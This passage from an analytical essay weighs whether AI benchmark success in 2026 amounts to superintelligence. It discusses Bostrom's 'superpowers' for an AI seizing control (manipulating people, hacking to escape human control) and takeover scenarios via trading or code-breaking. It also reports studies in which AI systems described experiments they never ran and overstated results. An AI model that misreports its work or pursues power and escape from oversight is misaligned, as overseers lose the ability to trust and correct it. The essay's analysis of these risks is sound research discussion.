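On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, dates from 1859 and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*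 (November 2026).

Claude's result is compared with the work of everyone who had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis over 167 years, which is about as strong a human comparison as possible. But Claude worked with Levent Alpöge, who said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Like Medallion's profits, the result shows that a person with a machine beat people without one.

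OpenAI's release of 6 October is better evidence of how often AI succeeds than a single impressive proof, because the number of attempts is known. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that an unreleased model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It produced 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026).

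The model solved 372 of 4,000 open problems, or about 9%. No person had solved any of them before. A mathematician who spent one week on each problem would need 77 years to get through the list.

The rate is still hard to interpret. A problem can be open because many brilliant people have failed to solve it or because hardly anyone has tried. Counting problems gives equal weight to both kinds, and to partial progress and full solutions. The Riemann hypothesis was not neglected, so AI's successes aren't confined to neglected problems, but that doesn't show how many of the 372 were hard.

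A test on open problems also leaves out the problems people have already solved. Suppose mathematicians pose 10,000 problems and solve 6,000 of them, and a program can solve 372 of the other 4,000, which gives it a score of 9% on the open problems. Whether it beats the mathematicians overall depends on how many of the 6,000 it can also solve. If it can solve 95% of them, its total is 6,072 and it narrowly wins, but if it can solve only 90%, its total is 5,772 and it narrowly loses.

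The RLI has the opposite bias from tests of tasks that people have failed to do, which favor AI. It favors people because it contains only projects that a professional had finished. A fair comparison would use tasks chosen before people or AI had tried them.

The best models now score almost perfectly on hard problems with known answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and Latent Space gives the figure more exactly as 97.6%. Programs are therefore probably better than all but a few people, and perhaps everyone, at solving or proving mathematical problems that someone else has stated. Deciding which problems are worth stating is a different task, and no mechanical test exists for it.

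### The 2016 list

Testers who choose tasks today know what AI can do, which may influence their choices. A list from ten years ago avoids this problem. In March 2016, Grace (2016), of the forecasting project AI Impacts, asked readers for concrete tasks that AI could not yet do but might manage before it surpassed people at everything. AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) lists the 32 tasks included in a survey of AI researchers that year.

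Three of the 32 tasks are physical (folding laundry, assembling LEGO sets and running a five-kilometer race), so they fall outside a claim about intellectual tasks. AI is improving at physical work too. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a Google system sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for the previous version.

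The table gives the position on some of the other 29.

| Task on the 2016 list | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms | Done |
| Translate as well as an unskilled bilingual person | Done |
| Write a history essay that would get high grades | Done |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | Done, judging by results on harder problems |
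| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | Done |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which theorems to prove | Proofs done; choosing the theorems not clearly shown |
| Play a random computer game as well as a novice after ten minutes | Done for some unfamiliar games, but not for fast ones |
| Handle phone banking without annoying customers more than people do | Unclear without a comparison of customers' reactions |
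| Write a song good enough for the US Top 40, or a best-selling novel | Unclear, because sales also depend on promotion and luck |
| Translate a newly discovered language from a single bilingual document | Unclear, because suitable languages rarely turn up |

Poker was one of the earlier tasks at which AI beat professionals. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes how the program Libratus beat four professionals by a wide margin in 2017, and how Pluribus did the same against professionals in six-player games in 2019. The ability to learn new games came later. ARC-AGI-3 puts players into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and GPT-6 Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models went from struggling at the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at the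 basic difficulty within six months. These games let players stop and think, but in July the Center for AI Safety still listed playtesting a real-time game among the jobs AI could not do.

Most of the unclear cases are hard to test rather than known failures of AI. The song and the novel are hard to test for the same reason as Kokotajlo's film and the Music Lab songs: no level of quality guarantees a hit.

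AI has done well on this list, but that doesn't settle the claim about most tasks. Grace asked for tasks close to existing AI projects, so the list favours tasks that researchers were already working on. Many items also compare AI with weak performers, such as an unskilled translator or a novice player. A reader of Grace's post suggested asking when one system could do several of the tasks, which is close to the one-system reading of the claim. In 2016 that looked like a much harder goal. Today a single language model can do most of the written tasks in the table and write code to do some of the others.

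### Where people still lead

People's remaining advantages are clearest on tasks that nobody has prepared for a model. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from their own organization, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the available marks. In November, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the standard expected of an employee. Eleven tasks at one employer is a small sample, but the graders knew what good work looked like.

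Finding the relevant facts is often a large part of professional work. GDPval supplies these facts with the task, whereas GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, requires the model to find them. In one exercise, a model must search about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. Under30CEO reports that the best model completed 12% of the work overall, and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. The College Fix's *'Far from human level'* (2026) describes a similar result from Berkeley, where popular models scored below 25% on tasks from more than 50 industries. Neither score shows how people would have done under the same conditions, and a junior lawyer given eight hours and 2,000 files might also score low.

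People are also better at noticing things they weren't asked about. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work by a company that sells AI training data, includes a client called Anna who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. A good accountant would also have told her that she would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past August 2027, but the agent didn't mention it. Because the agent did the well-defined task correctly and missed something outside the question, this kind of failure counts against AI as an accountant more than against the claim about well-defined tasks.

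AI agents are unreliable even when the instructions are clear. ShellBench tests them on personal errands that involve emails, calendars and receipts. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* reports that when each task was run three times identically, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks. In one task, agents overlooked the need to pick up a child from school 79.5% of the time, more often than most parents would.

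In science, AI systems often misreport what they did. Inc. Russia describes a test in which Carnegie Mellon researchers gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions set in the original research, and 114 failed a check for scientific integrity, usually because they described work that the system had not done. GPT-6 Astra was one of the systems tested and also judged the papers. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two-thirds of the time, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Astra also had the best result, with 11 of its 15 papers free of violations.

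In mathematics, a proof checker rejects a false step immediately, so a system can try again until it succeeds, but no automatic check reveals that an experiment in a plasma physics paper never took place. AI outperforms people by the most where work can be checked quickly and exactly, and falls furthest behind where someone has to open the files and look. The RLI ran into this difficulty when it tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people had accepted only 6.25%.

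People's lead over AI has been shrinking quickly in 2026, and in some areas, such as forecasting contests, it has almost disappeared. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* considers a claim very close to the one in dispute, that an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. It judges this "almost" true of Fable 5.2, because the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. That seems about right for the kind of work in the RLI. The best models are probably already better than the typical professional at office documents, and they are better than nearly everyone at stated mathematical problems.

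## Whether success at tasks amounts to the abilities meant by superintelligence

Even if programs outperformed people at nearly every well-defined task, Kokotajlo's other objection would stand. He took superintelligence to mean doing everything that matters strategically and economically, whether or not anyone can define it as a task. Bostrom listed the abilities he thought mattered most, so we can consider the objection one ability at a time.

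### Bostrom's six abilities

*Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes and comments from a 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's book, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. The table pairs each with a well-defined task that would test part of it.

| Ability | What an AI could use it for | A well-defined version | What that version leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | Train a given model to a given score in less time | Finding changes that make models more capable in general |
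| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals against opposition | Win a strategy game | Opponents who can change the rules |
| Social manipulation | Gaining support and escaping human control | Persuade volunteers to give up a £20 bonus | Persuading people to take serious risks |
| Hacking | Stealing money and hardware, and escaping human control | Find a flaw in a given program | Deciding which systems matter |
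| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance or spacecraft | Design a battery that stores a stated amount of energy | Choosing which technology to develop |
| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on other aims | Make a film that takes $10 million | Running a business for decades as markets change |

Both of Kokotajlo's tasks belong to economic productivity, which is easy to test because money is easy to count. Strategizing is the hardest of the six abilities to test. A trial of a ten-year plan takes ten years and tests only one plan against one set of opponents. Existing tests of social manipulation may measure the wrong thing. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people often give money to charity anyway, so persuading someone to donate a £20 bonus is weak evidence of an ability to get people to act against their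 own interests.

Bostrom's standard is also far higher than any human benchmark used in the tests so far. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world. A film that grosses $10 million contributes less than a ten-millionth of the world's annual output, so a system could make hundreds of hits without coming near the standard for economic productivity.

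Whether a system meets the standard also depends on its rivals. If two companies had equally capable systems, neither system would have a superpower, since the rest of the world would include the other one. The AI researcher Richard Ngo instead requires a superintelligence to do better than all of humanity could if people coordinated globally without other advanced AI. Both companies' systems could pass that test.

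An AI wouldn't need all six abilities at the start. Bostrom suggests that one with strong AI research skills could build its own social skills, and some members of the reading group thought that money or persuasion could get the researchers' help instead. Success in one area could therefore matter a great deal if it led to the other abilities.

### Choosing tasks, slow feedback and compounding errors

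Most tests of AI begin after a person has decided what is worth doing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect specifying tasks to become a bigger part of human work, because saying exactly what you want is a surprisingly large part of any outsourced project. OpenAI's experience fits this so far. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the priorities and judged the results. Agents rarely did high-level planning, though researchers may not have asked them to.

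Strategic work also gives little feedback to learn from. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala cites a classification that puts chess masters, accountants and weather forecasters among the professions that perform well, and stock brokers, court judges and intelligence analysts among those that perform badly. Good, prompt feedback explains much of the difference. Ngo similarly argues that machine learning may need billions of practice attempts, but there are few chief executives to learn from, and their decisions depend on everything from the company's culture to its relations with governments.

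A third difficulty is that errors compound, as in the earlier example of a ten-step film project. If each of n steps independently succeeds with probability p, the whole plan succeeds with probability

p^n

If a plan has 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of success, the chance of completing it is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With 100 steps, it is 0.6%. For a 90% chance of completing 20 steps, each step would need a success rate of about 99.5%. A system could therefore do very well on tests of single steps and still usually fail to complete the plan.

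Long plans also rely on predictions, which become less accurate further into the future. Sotala explains that small errors in the initial measurements grow over time, as in weather forecasting, so predicting further ahead can require exponentially more data. He adds that such limits don't imply that humans are close to them.

### Checking, copying and practice

The compounding calculation assumes that nobody notices a failed step. Suppose instead that the system detects every failure and can try each failed step once more. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the 20-step plan succeeds about 95% of the time. If the system notices only half of its failures, the plan succeeds about 59% of the time. The plan's success therefore depends heavily on how well the system can check its own work.

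Some steps don't allow a second try, such as when a negotiator reveals a secret. But errors compound for people too, and they still complete projects with thousands of steps because they check each other's work and change their plans. Compounding errors put AI at a disadvantage only if it makes more mistakes than people do or is worse at recovering from them.

A second reply is that AIs can be copied. Training an AI is expensive, but running another copy is relatively cheap, so Ngo expects that superintelligence might consist of many copies that divide up the work. George3d6 had argued that 70 billion people wouldn't be much better than 7 billion. Kokotajlo answered that extra brains do help significantly, and that artificial ones could also be faster, cheaper and better organized.

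Copies help less when they share faults. If 101 advisers each have an independent 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, their majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. Copies are more useful for trying many different approaches, if there is a way to tell which one worked.

The third reply is that AI can learn to plan by practicing on other tasks. Ngo distinguishes AI trained specifically for each task from AI that handles new tasks by generalizing from earlier experience. People are his main example of such generalizing. A chief executive can use skills such as abstraction and communication, which did not evolve for running companies. An AI might likewise practice following instructions in a simulated world and then adapt quickly to a real company.

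Ngo's distinction affects how much we can infer from a test score. A system that has practiced on thousands of tax returns may do a new one perfectly without being any better at strategy. A system that learned to do tax returns from a few examples might learn other work just as fast. Current language models generalize from enormous amounts of text, but their makers also train them on particular kinds of task. Their success at unfamiliar puzzle games is good evidence of general learning, though it doesn't show that the learning extends to problems where a decision takes years to show results.

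### Many specialists instead of one mind

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that task success could add up to superintelligence without any single system having all the abilities. He describes a large collection of AI services, each doing a job such as translation or engineering design. Some of these services would develop new ones. When somebody needed a task done that no existing service could do, the collection would produce one that could. The collection would therefore be generally capable even if each service was narrow.

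A translation service is an example of a part that could be superhuman without being strategic. Drexler notes that deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry could improve its translations. The service would still only turn one text into another, which would not require planning ahead.

He also separates learning from competence, and thinks standard definitions of superintelligence confuse the two. A bright child learns quickly but can't yet do much, while a finished translation program can do a great deal but may have stopped learning. Even a perfect general learner would need time and information to become competent at any particular task. Most of the tests discussed so far measure competence, so they may not show whether a system that fails a task would soon learn it, or whether one that succeeds can learn anything new.

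Drexler's account weakens the requirement that one system do everything, but it leaves open who would direct the collection of systems. He expects people to keep strategic decisions because these have higher stakes and are less urgent than tactical ones, and because people can evaluate an AI's advice before acting on it. The last reason is doubtful for decisions that are hard to test. A minister who can't tell which of two ten-year plans is better may follow whichever the AI recommends, and would then be making the decision only in name.

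Drexler also expected little extra value from general agents, AI systems that plan and act for themselves across many kinds of work. Companies have since built such agents, and they have many users. But most of these agents do bounded jobs for people, which is closer to his picture than to a single mind pursuing its own aims.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such tool and see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people working with it. They also think people can prevent even very capable systems from gaining dangerous power.

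*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, argues that the problems of defining intelligence would not matter if the gap in intelligence were large enough. It compares their doubts about measuring intelligence to doubts about measuring size. It is unclear whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. People may likewise disagree about whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but not about whether Mozart was more intelligent than a tree shrew.

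The reply also disputes that human performance marks a natural limit, even in forecasting, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to gain little. People with better methods have repeatedly surpassed the best forecasters of earlier periods. In 1980, before researchers identified superforecasters, someone might have thought professional pundits were the limit. This is a good reason not to assume that the limit is at the current human level, but it doesn't show how much higher the limit is.

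The comparison with size answers the objection about definitions better than the one about power, because a jumbo jet is larger than a person but a pilot controls it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing, so the disagreement is mainly about what happens between an AI becoming capable and becoming powerful. They expect companies and regulators to limit what is handed over to AI, partly because unreliable systems are bad for business. The AI Futures Project expects the most aggressive users to determine how fast AI is given more to do, starting with the AI companies, which are lightly regulated and very good at using AI.

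Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who reviewed Bostrom's book, questioned the link between intelligence and power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared gave no animal such power. An advanced AI might therefore be to people as an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no control over the mouse's world.

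A member of the reading group answered that elephants and humans can both exist, and that today's supercomputers might already be like the elephants. The existence of elephants might even suggest that something like humans will follow. Davis's example shows that more intelligence doesn't always bring more power, so we can't simply extrapolate from test scores. But it doesn't rule out a threshold beyond which it does, because animal brains grew for a long time before one species began to accumulate knowledge across generations.

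### Tools and resources

George3d6's serious argument was that tools and resources limit progress more than intelligence does. Bronze Age people could not make steel, however clever they were, because they lacked the furnaces and trade networks. If the physicist Max Planck had never lived, somebody else would probably have made his discoveries a few years later, but Planck could not have made them in a tribe of hunter-gatherers. A superintelligent scientist would still have to persuade people to supply materials and wait while factories built the equipment.

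A simple calculation shows when this matters. If thinking takes a fraction f of a project's time and AI makes the thinking instantaneous, the project becomes

1 / (1 − f)

times as fast. Where thinking takes half of a ten-year project, it still takes five years. Where thinking takes 90% of it, the project takes only one year.

Kokotajlo conceded that AI would eventually run into physical bottlenecks, such as the speed of factory robots or of DNA synthesis, but thought there was a lot of room for improvement before then. Better thinking can also shorten the physical work, since an engineer who needs 10 prototypes instead of 100 spends less time waiting for the workshop. But thinking alone can't reveal how a drug affects people after ten years if nobody has taken it for that long.

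The bottleneck argument is therefore strongest for technology research and for making physical goods. It is much weaker for hacking and persuasion, where an AI needs mainly computers and a way to communicate. Both men's arguments are consistent with AI quickly becoming superhuman at hacking and persuasion but improving medicine only slowly.

### Could a stock picker take over the world?

A system that could reliably do Kokotajlo's stock task would at least make a lot of money. In the earlier example of a thousand stocks, the best one beat the average by about 130 percentage points a year. If the average stock returned 10% a year, an investor who always picked the best one would multiply their money by 2.4 each year. Savings of $100,000 would grow to about $9 billion in 13 years, before taxes and trading costs.

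Some members of the reading group feared a more extreme version, in which a trading system gathered trillions of dollars and its owner used the money to gain power or to develop more general AI. Another member dismissed the danger, arguing that the world would close its stock markets, or require buyers to come to the trading floor in person and sign paper documents, rather than let one trader dominate.

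Authorities sometimes restrict automated trading. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which high-speed trading programs probably played a part. The crash led to new curbs, including automatic pauses in trading. Those curbs are much milder than closing the markets, and a sudden crash is far easier to notice than one investor steadily getting richer. Governments would probably react, though perhaps late, to a trader that owned a tenth of the world's companies.

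A fund's size is a more dependable obstacle to its growth. At the Medallion fund's average return after fees, $10 billion would become $1 trillion in 14 years, but Renaissance had to keep the fund small to keep it profitable. A perfect stock picker would face the same problem, because its purchases would push up prices and other investors would copy them. Another member of the group argued that a trading AI could make some billions, but would then have to buy and run companies to get much further.

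Running companies requires abilities beyond stock selection, such as hiring people and negotiating with governments. One participant was more worried by an AI with a fleet of self-driving ships and trucks than by one that could only trade, because the first would already be able to act in the physical world. A trading system also depends on courts and banks to recognize what it owns. Success at stock selection would give the system's owner a great deal of money, and possibly of influence, but the system itself might lack the skills to use either.

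### AI that does AI research

Of the abilities Bostrom describes, intelligence amplification now has the most direct evidence, because AI companies use their own models in research. Much of that research can be divided into tasks. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty, in six categories, and rated each from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Success also varied widely by type of work, as agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run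 but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs and serves finished models.

Having original ideas is harder to divide into tasks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The models achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain, despite running experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Their write-ups also overstated the results. This was a single, demanding target, so a low score doesn't mean the models never have useful ideas.

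In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents even more freedom. They took the central questions of two unpublished research papers and gave an agent six days on each, with $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had to write papers good enough for a leading conference. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

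The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but both papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but they went wrong by testing the ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and giving them up too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

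This result weakens the hope that checking and retrying will solve the problem of long projects, because a check improves a plan only if the agent then does something different. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents needed a new approach, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

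The study covers only two papers, the graders knew AI had written them, and the main agents were weaker than today's best models. A second run, with GPT-5.6 Sol, produced nearly all the same mistakes. The comparison also favors people, because the original researchers had worked on their questions for months. Another human team given six days might have failed too.

Agents do much better when researchers give them a number to improve. Kirgis and colleagues mention tests in which agents beat expert humans at speeding up the training of a small language model. In one of these tests, by the company Prime Intellect, no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning changes resembled ones already in the literature. METR (2026) warned in July that solving such "toy" problems may not mean agents can improve the highly optimized methods that leading companies use.

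At AI companies, people still supply most of the main ideas, though this has begun to change. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Another researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

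Anthropic describes a larger role for AI. According to The Decoder, the company reported in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its research. But counting decisions can mislead in the same way as counting tasks. If an AI makes 95 choices about how to run experiments and a person makes five about which projects to pursue, the person may still determine most of what the research achieves.

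### Breaking codes

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure, includes well-defined tasks that could matter strategically. Suppose an AI found a mathematical weakness in a code that banks and governments use. Experts could check whether an attack based on it worked, and whoever knew how to carry it out could gain power from other people's secrets.

Cryptographers around the world look for such weaknesses, so finding a new one would come much closer to Bostrom's standard than beating a single expert would. It still wouldn't be a hacking superpower, because an attacker would need enough computing power to exploit the weakness and a way to reach systems that use the code, and defenders could switch to a different code once they learned of it.

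People might also have made the strategic decisions. If they chose which code the AI should attack, and then decided whether to publish the weakness, warn the banks or keep it secret, the AI would have solved a very hard problem without making any of the decisions needed to gain power from the solution.
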